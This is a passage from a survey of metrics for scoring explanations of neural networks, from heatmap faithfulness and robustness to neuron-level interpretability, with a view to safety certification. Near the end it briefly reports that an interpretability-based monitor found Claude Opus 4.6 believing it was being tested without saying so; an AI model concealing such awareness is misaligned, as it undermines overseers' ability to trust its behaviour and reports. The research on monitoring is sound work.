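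A good baseline should remove information while keeping the image natural. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both. For most of them, the network still assigned high confidence to some class when given only the baseline image. The researchers therefore optimised a baseline image to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off between the two goals, but the baseline depends on the network, so different networks are no longer scored against the same baseline.

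Saifullah and colleagues chose their baselines by a simpler rule. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features with each candidate and kept the one that reduced the network's performance least, reasoning that any extra drop probably came from unnatural inputs. The trade-off in *Back to the Baseline* suggests a weakness in this rule, because a baseline that removes little information may also cause only a small drop.

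Infidelity has a similar problem, because the distribution of changes to the input largely determines which explanation method scores best. Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different distribution.

### Robustness

Two nearly identical street photographs should not get completely different explanations. Robustness metrics compare the explanation of an input x with the explanations of inputs z close to it:

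maximum sensitivity = largest distance between φ(x) and φ(z)

local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ ÷ ‖x − z‖

Lower values are better for both the Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity. The Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, so an explanation can change somewhat with the input and still score well. Bhatt and colleagues' version of maximum sensitivity includes only neighbouring inputs for which the network gives the same output.

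These metrics are the easiest to satisfy with a useless explanation, because an identical heatmap for every input gets a perfect score of 0. Accurate explanations often score worse. Suppose the attribution is each weight multiplied by its input. If the head becomes slightly clearer and a rises from 1 to 1.1, the attribution changes from (3, 2, 0, 1) to (3.3, 2, 0, 1). The distance is 0.3 and the Lipschitz ratio is 3, even though the attribution changed only because the head now contributes more.

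Less extreme cheating is also possible. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz value of SmoothGrad is at most the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. A user can therefore make this upper limit as low as desired by adding more noise, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and less of the actual input. Smoothing isn't always a trick, though, since Yeh and colleagues found that the right amount can improve both sensitivity and infidelity.

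Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed the local Lipschitz estimate in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* and found that most explanation methods of the time were not robust. They used the values only to compare methods, because what counts as a reasonable value depends on the application, so an assessor would struggle to derive a pass mark from them.

The formulas also call for the "largest" value, but the software usually finds only the largest value among the points it samples. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed maximum sensitivity from 20 randomly altered copies of each input. That is a practical number, but an explanation could change far more at a point that wasn't sampled.

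A more basic difficulty is that the network itself may be unstable. If a tiny change in the image makes it rely on the pavement instead of the head, a faithful explanation has to change just as abruptly. Restricting the comparison to neighbours with the same output does not solve this, because a network can produce the same output using different features. A poor robustness score may therefore be due to the explanation or to the network, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

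### Complexity

People cannot take in an explanation that gives some importance to every one of a million pixels. Complexity metrics therefore measure how strongly an attribution concentrates on a few features. Bhatt and colleagues convert the attribution into shares that add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| ÷ Σ|φⱼ|

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Lower values are better, and they range from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to the logarithm of the number of features, when all have the same importance. For the correct attribution, the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 0 and 1/6, so the entropy is 1.01 with the natural logarithm, or 1.46 bits with base 2. The wrong attribution has the same entropy because it contains the same four numbers in a different order.

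Sparseness usually means the Gini index, which economists use to measure the inequality of incomes. With the n absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest and k as the position in that list, it is:

sparseness = Σ (2k − n − 1) |φ₍ₖ₎| ÷ ( n Σ|φ₍ₖ₎| )

Here high is good. Both attributions score 0.42. No metric of this kind can tell them apart, because none of them uses the network.

An explanation gets the best possible entropy and sparseness scores if it puts all the importance on a single feature, regardless of which feature it is. The attribution (0, 0, 6, 0) puts it all on the lamp post, which has no influence on the output, yet its entropy is 0 and its sparseness is 0.75, the highest possible for four features.

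Complexity metrics have another weakness on images. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. To their surprise, methods that highlight a compact area, which seemed clearer to them, scored as more complex than methods that highlight a few individual pixels. All three complexity metrics they used treat each pixel separately, so a hundred bright pixels that form a head get the same score as a hundred pixels scattered over the street, although only the head is easy for a person to read.

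### Localisation

Localisation metrics compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. In the pointing game, an image counts as a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object:

pointing game = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

share of relevance inside = Σ φᵢ on the object ÷ Σ φᵢ over the whole image

Higher scores are better for both. The second formula normally uses only positive attributions. It is similar to interpretation precision, but it sums importance values and needs no threshold to decide which positions are "hot".

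In the example, the head and legs make up the pedestrian. The correct attribution scores a hit and places 5/6 of its importance on the pedestrian. The wrong attribution scores a miss because it ranks the lamp post highest, and it places 3/6 of its importance on the pedestrian.

This ranking is right only because the network relies on the pedestrian. Suppose training had instead produced f = 1a + 2b + 0c + 3d, which gives its largest weight to the pavement. The correct attribution would then be (1, 2, 0, 3), which scores a miss and a share of 3/6. The old attribution, (3, 2, 0, 1), would be false for this network but would still score a hit and a share of 5/6. The metric would therefore rate an explanation that hid a dangerous flaw above one that exposed it.

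Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same objection and add that nothing guarantees that a network reasons as people do. They also point out that a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image scores well without reference to the network, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Objects are less reliably centred in street scenes from a car's camera, but a heatmap that always highlights the area where pedestrians usually appear might score well there too.

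A low localisation score is still useful to a developer because it can indicate a bad explanation or a network that relies on the wrong part of the input, but other evidence is needed to tell which. Pereira and colleagues note that localisation is of little use for tables of numbers because they contain no regions.

### Axiomatic checks

An axiomatic metric measures how far an explanation departs from a mathematical rule that its inventors think every good attribution should obey. The best-known rule is completeness, which says that the attributions must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline x′:

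Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The metric is the gap between the two sides, so 0 is best. Integrated gradients satisfies the rule by construction, which is why its two attributions in the first section added up exactly to the output of 6. Saifullah and colleagues found integrated gradients among the best methods on this metric, but its score reflects how accurately the software computed the integral more than how good the method is.

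A meaningless attribution can easily satisfy completeness. The wrong attribution adds up to 6, just like the correct one, and so does (0, 0, 6, 0). Adding the missing amount to an arbitrary feature makes any attribution complete.

Non-sensitivity is a stricter check. It counts the features that have an attribution or an effect on the output, but not both. The correct attribution has no such features. The wrong one has two, since the lamp post has an attribution but no effect and the pavement has an effect but no attribution. In a deep network, however, almost every pixel may have some tiny effect. A uniformly grey heatmap then passes, because it gives every pixel a nonzero value.

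The table compares the correct and the wrong attribution with the one that puts everything on the lamp post, using removal to 0.

| Metric | Good score | Correct (3, 2, 0, 1) | Wrong (1, 2, 3, 0) | Lamp post only (0, 0, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, mean output | Low | 1.0 | 2.75 | 2.5 to 3.5, depending on how ties are ordered |
| Faithfulness correlation, single features | High | 1 | −0.4 | −0.77 |
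| Infidelity, single features | Low | 0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Entropy, in bits | Low | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Sparseness | High | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Completeness, gap | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-sensitivity, violations | Low | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A developer who reported only entropy, sparseness and completeness could present the lamp-post explanation as the best of the three. If the software gave that explanation for every input, the explanation would also score perfectly on robustness. Dembinsky and colleagues describe proposals to merge several metrics into a single score, for instance by a weighted sum, but find no agreement on how to do it. A weighted sum can also give a false explanation a good score because it is simple.

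### What the catalogues cover

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) compiled an influential catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, found 606 matches, and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, a third supported it with only a few selected examples. About a fifth tested their method on people, and fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the field of application.

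From these papers they extracted 29 ways of scoring explanations without human subjects and sorted them by twelve properties, which they call Co-12.

| Property | What a good explanation does | Scoring methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Reflects what the network really computes | 6 |
| Completeness | Covers much of the network's behaviour | 4 |
| Continuity | Stays similar for similar inputs | 3 |
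| Contrastivity | Distinguishes this output from other possible ones | 3 |
| Compactness | Stays short | 3 |
| Covariate complexity | Uses features that people understand | 2 |
| Context | Suits the user's needs | 2 |
| Coherence | Agrees with existing knowledge | 2 |
| Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs | 1 |
| Composition | Has a clear format | 1 |
| Confidence | Gives an accurate indication of certainty | 1 |
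| Controllability | Lets the user correct or influence it | 1 |

The table counts each evaluation method once, under its main property. Correctness has the most methods, but researchers had not used them the most. In papers that introduced a new explanation method, the properties tested most often were coherence (how reasonable an explanation seems) and one part of completeness (how well it matches the network's outputs). Many of these papers tested only one property, often coherence, although a certifier would want to see correctness first.

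"Completeness" in this table does not mean the axiom of the same name, and in 2018 Cheng and colleagues used the word in a third sense, for the coverage of the training data. Such clashes in terminology are common. Gipiškis and Kurasova examined eleven surveys of explanation metrics from 2021 to 2025 and found papers that used the same name for different formulas or called a single property by several names. They also found that researchers often introduce a metric without saying which property it measures, and that some metrics have been defined but have no software implementation.

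Toolkits implement some of these metrics. Quantus contains 27, which Pereira and colleagues divide into nine for faithfulness, six for localisation, four for robustness, three for complexity, three axiomatic checks and two for randomisation. It accepts any explanation expressed as a list of feature importances. *OpenXAI* (2022) is narrower, with 11 metrics for faithfulness and stability according to Dembinsky and colleagues' overview, but it also supplies datasets, ready-made explanation methods and public leaderboards. Better-known packages such as Captum mainly generate explanations and offer only one or two metrics.

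The catalogue by Dembinsky and colleagues is the largest. They went through 1,459 publications, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or variant. They then merged metrics that work similarly into 41 groups. Of these, 18 mainly measure faithfulness, which they call fidelity, and 3 more measure it secondarily. Another 12 groups measure plausibility to people. Only two groups measure whether a method can explain every input, two measure whether it gives the same explanation when run again, and one measures how fast it runs.

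A property can have few metrics without being neglected. Running time needs only one, because anyone can measure it with a clock. Faithfulness matters most, but it has many metrics because there is no accepted way to measure it. The main gap is in metrics for explanations that are not attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 groups of metrics that apply to attributions, but only two that researchers had used for explanations in ordinary language.

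They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. Klein and colleagues write that the raw scores "have no semantic meaning", so they analyse only rankings. A ranking can help a developer choose between two explanation methods, but the best of 17 methods may still be too poor to serve as evidence.

Gipiškis and Kurasova's form at least prompts the inventors of a metric to consider its use. When two metrics conflict, the user must state which property has priority in the intended application, and why. In their example, deletion has priority over insertion when a safety audit needs to identify the features that the network cannot do without. This ties the choice of metric to a safety purpose, though not to a specific requirement.

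The 2025 catalogue also allows a broad check of Aravantinos and Diehl's claim about traceability, because it sorts every group of metrics into one of five classes by what the metrics need to work. None of the classes calls for a requirement. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the input, thirteen also use the network's outputs or internal activity, seven alter the input, six alter the network, and two need specially prepared data or models.

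The two groups that need special preparation come closest, because one of them includes comparisons with regions that people have marked as important. An engineer could derive such regions from a requirement, for instance that detecting a pedestrian shall depend on the pedestrian's own pixels. The localisation score would then be evidence about that requirement. But if the engineer forgot a requirement, nobody would mark regions for it, and the omission would not affect the score.

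## Metrics that score the internal parts of a network

Heatmap metrics deal with one output at a time. Other metrics score the parts inside a network, such as single neurons, by how well a person can describe what each part responds to. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. These metrics matter for traceability because a requirement to detect pedestrians must be linked to something in the network, and a neuron shown to detect pedestrians would be a natural candidate.

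### Overlap with labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues proposed an early metric of this kind for image networks. In these networks, a unit is a group of neurons that apply the same weights, each at a different position in the image. Their outputs, called activations, form a coarse map of where in the image the unit responds.

Software compares these maps with a large collection of images that carry labels for objects, parts of objects, materials, colours and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it finds the level that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the images, marks every pixel above that level as active, and calculates the overlap with each concept across the whole collection:

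IoU = pixels that are active and show the concept ÷ pixels that are active or show the concept

IoU stands for "intersection over union" and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose pedestrians cover 10,000 pixels, a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, and the two areas share 2,500. Together they cover 17,500 pixels, so the IoU is 2,500/17,500, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and they score a layer by the number of different concepts its units detect.

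*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low. In the example, a unit would pass with a shared area of 770 pixels, although it would miss 92% of the pedestrian area and 92% of its active area would lie outside it. A low threshold is partly justified because a unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can score at most 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks remains stable under other thresholds, but this does not establish whether a particular unit detects pedestrians.

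Bau's team had human raters check the labels, using only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection has few labels for the simple patterns in that layer. A unit that detects something outside the list of concepts gets a low score even if its function is clear.

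Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units and replaced each unit's activation with a random mixture of all 256. The next layer can exactly undo this change, so the altered network gives the same output as the original for every input, but its units detected 80% fewer concepts. They concluded that training tends to align concepts with single units. The result matters for certification because it shows that two networks with identical behaviour can get very different interpretability scores, so the score cannot be evidence that a network behaves correctly.

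Overlap also does not show that the network uses the unit, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out. In the toy network from the first section, the neuron z₄ has no connection to the first output, y₁, so it could overlap perfectly with pedestrians and still contribute nothing to the "pedestrian" score.

### Testing units on people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, directly measured whether people understand units. A participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

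The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) and 89 million, and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. When the examples were photographs, participants scored about 80% on every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Artificial images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped participants less than photographs did.

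*Network Dissection* had ranked GoogLeNet below the deeper ResNet. Both results can be right, because Bau and colleagues counted the concepts matched by a layer's units, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When they tripled the number of units in a layer, the count rose.

The 80% score also came from an easy task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in a large collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activations. Scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they fell almost to chance. Units that had been easy to understand in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. Participants had learned to recognise what activates a unit most and least, but they had learned much less about its behaviour on other images, which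 a car's network also has to handle.

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is small by current standards.

### Descriptions written by a model

Researchers who study language models have replaced the human participants with other language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trace the method to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023. One model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "words for fog". A second model receives only the description and predicts the unit's activation on each word of a text. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

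Suppose the actual activations on the five words "slow down in thick fog" are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 8. The second model predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 from the description. The correlation between the actual and predicted activations is 0.875, even though the description leaves out the response to "thick".

Because this takes a lot of compute, researchers often use a less demanding test called fuzzing. Software marks words in a set of passages, correctly in some and wrongly in others, and a model uses the description to pick out the correctly marked passages. The result is usually reported as an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random correctly marked passage above a random wrongly marked one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

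Single neurons scored poorly at first. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. For example, a well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

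Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the activations x of one layer by way of a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero:

z = W₁x + b, keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to 0

x̂ = W₂z + c

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to make the copy x̂ as close to x as possible. Each position in z is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, because only a few can be active at once. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many latents as the layer has activations, with k = 32.

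They then used a randomisation test, like those for heatmaps, to check whether high scores show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, they compared each trained model with versions with random weights. They trained autoencoders on all the versions, sampled 100 latents from each, and had a large language model describe and score them.

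For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that replaced the words with random noise scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and other researchers have found clear differences between the two for one-layer language models and for models trained on chess games. The scores therefore failed to separate trained from random versions in the larger language models in the test, but not in every network.

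Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve patterns present in the text. A latent that responds only to the word "fog" is easy to describe, and it can exist in a network that has learned nothing. They also measured how many different words activate each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The autoencoders may therefore have described the random networks accurately, but the usual scores don't distinguish such simple latents from learned ones. A random network cannot meet a requirement about pedestrians except by luck, so a high score for its parts is not evidence that it meets the requirement.

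### Benchmarks for autoencoders and circuits

*SAEBench* (2025) scores sparse autoencoders on automated interpretability and several other tests. Its sparse probing test checks whether a few latents are enough to tell that a text contains a given concept. Its unlearning test checks whether switching off latents can remove selected knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. Autoencoders with better results on the usual scores did not reliably do better on practical tests like these.

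The test for feature absorption is the most relevant one for a certifier. Feature absorption happens when a latent for a general concept stays inactive in certain cases because a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a "pedestrian" latent might not activate for pedestrians with umbrellas. Its description would seem accurate on most examples, so an engineer who relied on it would not notice the exception.

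The other benchmark, by Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and five language models. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a set of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that together perform a task. To test one, software disables everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the network's performance remains:

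faithfulness = performance of the circuit ÷ performance of the whole network

Researchers test a circuit, a subset of the network's parts, by comparing its performance with that of the full network. They usually first subtract from both the performance that remains when every part is disabled. They repeat the test for circuits of different sizes and use the area under the resulting curve as the score, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains.

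The toy network shows how much faithfulness depends on the inputs. For the input (1, 2), the first output is 3, and a circuit of z₁ and z₃ also produces 3, so its faithfulness is 1. For the input (2, 1), the first output is 6, but the circuit still produces 3, so its faithfulness is 0.5. An engineer who tested only inputs like (1, 2) would conclude that z₂ is irrelevant.

The second track tests methods for locating causal variables, which are quantities a network might compute on the way to its answer. Researchers name a variable, use a method to locate it in the activations, and change its value there. The method scores well if the output changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, which learns where the variable is from examples with known correct results, did best. Latents from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

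Mueller and colleagues think these results justify confidence that the field has made real progress, and later entries to the benchmark improved on them. Entries in the circuit track improved by combining several methods and discarding parts whose contribution was unstable. In the other track, more flexible, non-linear methods for locating variables performed substantially better.

### A return to single neurons

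In October 2026, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation and that most neurons are understandable. After ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates depend on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as one function. They also do not come from a test like Zimmermann's, in which people who know nothing about a unit have to predict its behaviour.

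*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from the company Goodfire, reports more of the missing tests. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and described them. Using a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, much like the first task in Zimmermann's experiment.

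In a stricter test, the team switched off a neuron, which made the network's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The test gives better evidence than a correlation because it measures the neuron's effect on the output, but the descriptions left 27% of that effect unexplained.

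Tigges and colleagues consider it reasonable to focus on strong activations because weak ones matter little. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each token (a word or part of a word) raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. But an average can hide large errors in rare cases, which especially concern safety engineers.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read that many descriptions to check a single output token.

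### What a link to a requirement would need

An engineer who wants to trace a requirement about pedestrians to a unit, a latent or a circuit would first have to show that the description of that part is complete. An assessor can read every line of a conventional function, but an interpretability score covers only the examples chosen for testing. A unit described as "pedestrians" might also respond to shop-window dummies, and the score would not reflect this unless the test images included some.

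Descriptions can also miss what a neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that makes a language model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John". Such mixtures may be uncommon, since a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But that result concerns sampled cases in language models, and an assessor would need to know about the particular neuron in the trace.

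A part of the network must also cause the behaviour attributed to it. Tests that switch parts off or change their values can establish this, and these tests are the main advance since 2017. *Network Dissection* and the automated interpretability scores cannot establish causation because they are based only on observations of the network.

Finally, the engineer would need to know that no other part produces the behaviour or interferes with it. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A trace would still be possible, since several functions in conventional software can also serve one requirement, but the engineer would have to find all the neurons involved. A faithful circuit helps with this because it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. However, the result holds only for the tested inputs, and disabling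 the other parts hides any interference from them.

The causal-variable test comes closest to taking a requirement as an input. For the 50-metre rule, an engineer could name "distance to the vehicle ahead" as the variable. The test would take the network's internal value for a vehicle 30 metres away, insert it while the network processes a picture of one 80 metres away, and check whether the output changes to a request for braking. If nothing in the network represented the distance, the score should be low. A low score could also mean that the method had tested the wrong part of the network, and a high score would not reveal learned behaviour that no requirement covers. Mueller and colleagues tested variables from language tasks, not safety requirements. Other researchers have started from the network instead, extracting rules from neurons and comparing them with requirements.

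### Partial tools in use

Two of the best-known teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

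Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it uses monitors based on such tools in its deployed systems. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one of these tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

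The reconstruction error measures how much information the text carries, but the training does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or understandable to people. The two models could in principle use a phrase in a way that no human reader would. The team therefore confirmed its findings with independent methods, which is practical for a few suspicious cases but much harder for every output of a deployed system.

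## What mathematics shows about scoring explanations

Nobody can prove that a metric picks out correct explanations without first defining what a correct explanation is. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the lack of such definitions is the field's main weakness.

### The missing definition

Researchers usually invent an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards. The LIME paper, for example, never stated which features the method should highlight, so importance came to mean whatever LIME highlighted. Axioms such as completeness rule out some bad attributions but don't define a correct one.

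People also want explanations to answer different questions. A regulator may ask whether a hiring network treats women unfairly, a doctor whether a diagnosis depends on something biologically irrelevant, and a developer which inputs the network uses at all. Haufe and colleagues point out that no current method answers all three questions and most attribution methods address only the developer's.

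Faithfulness metrics have the same limitation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote several of them in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the network, and how to combine the results. The second part uses the network's scores for the original and altered inputs but not the true answer, so these metrics can assess claims about the network but not about what it is supposed to detect.

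Haufe's team proposes reversing the order of work. Researchers would first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, design a method, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would improve secondary qualities such as robustness only after that. The team concedes that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users meant, so people from several disciplines would have to agree on the definition. Safety engineers face the same difficulty when they write requirements.

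The team gives the statistical association property as an example of a formal criterion. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target, the quantity the network should predict. Many popular methods lack it, and a very small example shows why.

### Suppressor variables

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a predictor with two inputs. The target z is either 1 or −1. The first input is z + n, where n is a disturbance unrelated to z, and the second input is n alone. Subtracting the second input from the first recovers the target exactly:

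f = (z + n) − n = z

For example, let z be 1 if a pedestrian is present and −1 if not, and let the daylight n be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. The first input is the brightness of part of an image, and the second comes from a light sensor. The best possible predictor is right 67% of the time with brightness alone, and does no better than chance with the light sensor alone. With both, it is always right. The second input is called a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by cancelling a disturbance, even though it carries no information about the target on its own.

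If there is a pedestrian and n = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the attribution (3, −2). Its infidelity is 0, the best possible score, because removing the first input lowers the output by 3 and removing the second raises it by 2. The attribution (1, 0), which gives the light sensor no importance, also adds up to 1 but has an infidelity of 4. The metric therefore gives a better score to the attribution that could lead someone to believe that daylight is evidence about pedestrians.

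The light sensor still looks important if we measure accuracy instead of the output, because accuracy falls from 100% to 67% when software sets the sensor's reading to zero.

The faithful attribution can still help a safety engineer who is studying sensor faults, because it shows that the network depends on the light sensor. Suppose there is no pedestrian and n = 2, so the inputs are 1 and 2 and the output is correctly −1. If the light sensor fails and reads 0, the output becomes 1, a false detection. But if the daylight itself changes, both inputs change together and the output stays the same.

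The size of a suppressor's weight can be equally misleading. If the light sensor were half as sensitive and output n/2, the best predictor would need a weight of −2 instead of −1, though the sensor would carry no more information than before. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that a linear model's weights mainly cancel the disturbance, so they don't show what the signal looks like.

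Wilming and colleagues derived exact formulas for a more general case, in which both inputs contain correlated noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear predictor has weights of 0.70 and −0.71. Pixel flipping, a faithfulness test that removes features and measures the loss of accuracy, assigns an importance of 1.02 to the informative input and 0.25 to the suppressor. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features, also assign importance to the suppressor.

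A few methods correctly give the light sensor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each input and the output, which measures how much they vary together. In the pedestrian example, the covariance is 1 for the brightness and 0 for the light sensor. The successful methods all use statistics of the data, whereas most of the others rely mainly on the network. The network alone isn't enough, because the same two weights could also belong to a predictor that combines two independent pieces of evidence. People can therefore misinterpret even a linear model that they can read in full.

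The statistical association property can exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with the alarm, so neither could be counted as important under this property, even though together they determine whether the alarm should sound. Wilming's team leaves such interactions to future work. The property is useful for finding individual features related to the target, but it can't serve as a universal definition of importance.

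The effect of suppressors in practice is also hard to estimate and likely to vary between applications, according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). In street scenes, lighting and weather could plausibly be suppressors. The paper recommends simulations with realistic data to check for such effects.

### Impossibility theorems

Suppressors can make an attribution mislead people about the target. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an attribution can also be uninformative about the network itself, even about its behaviour close to the input being explained. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the summing rule from the axiomatic checks. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of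 separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also requires a set of possible networks varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

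The problem appears even in a network with a single input. Suppose the input is 5, the baseline is 0, and a user wants to know whether raising the input would raise the output. The output of each network below changes linearly between the values shown.

| Behaviour between 4 and 6 | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
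| Falls | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises, with a different baseline output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When a network has one input, completeness means that the attribution must equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0. An attribution of 1 is therefore compatible with an output that rises, falls or stays constant around 5. The last network behaves exactly like the first between 4 and 6, but its attribution is 0. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs, because a network may depend on only one of them.

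Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rising" with probability p. The answer is right with probability p for the rising network and 1 − p for the falling one, so the two probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. In the language of statistical tests, the theorem limits any rule based only on the attribution to:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer for the two behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, which partly addresses the objection that training might never produce the worst-case networks. They consider a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient. In more than a quarter of cases, but fewer than half, the sign of the attribution wrongly indicates whether the output is rising.

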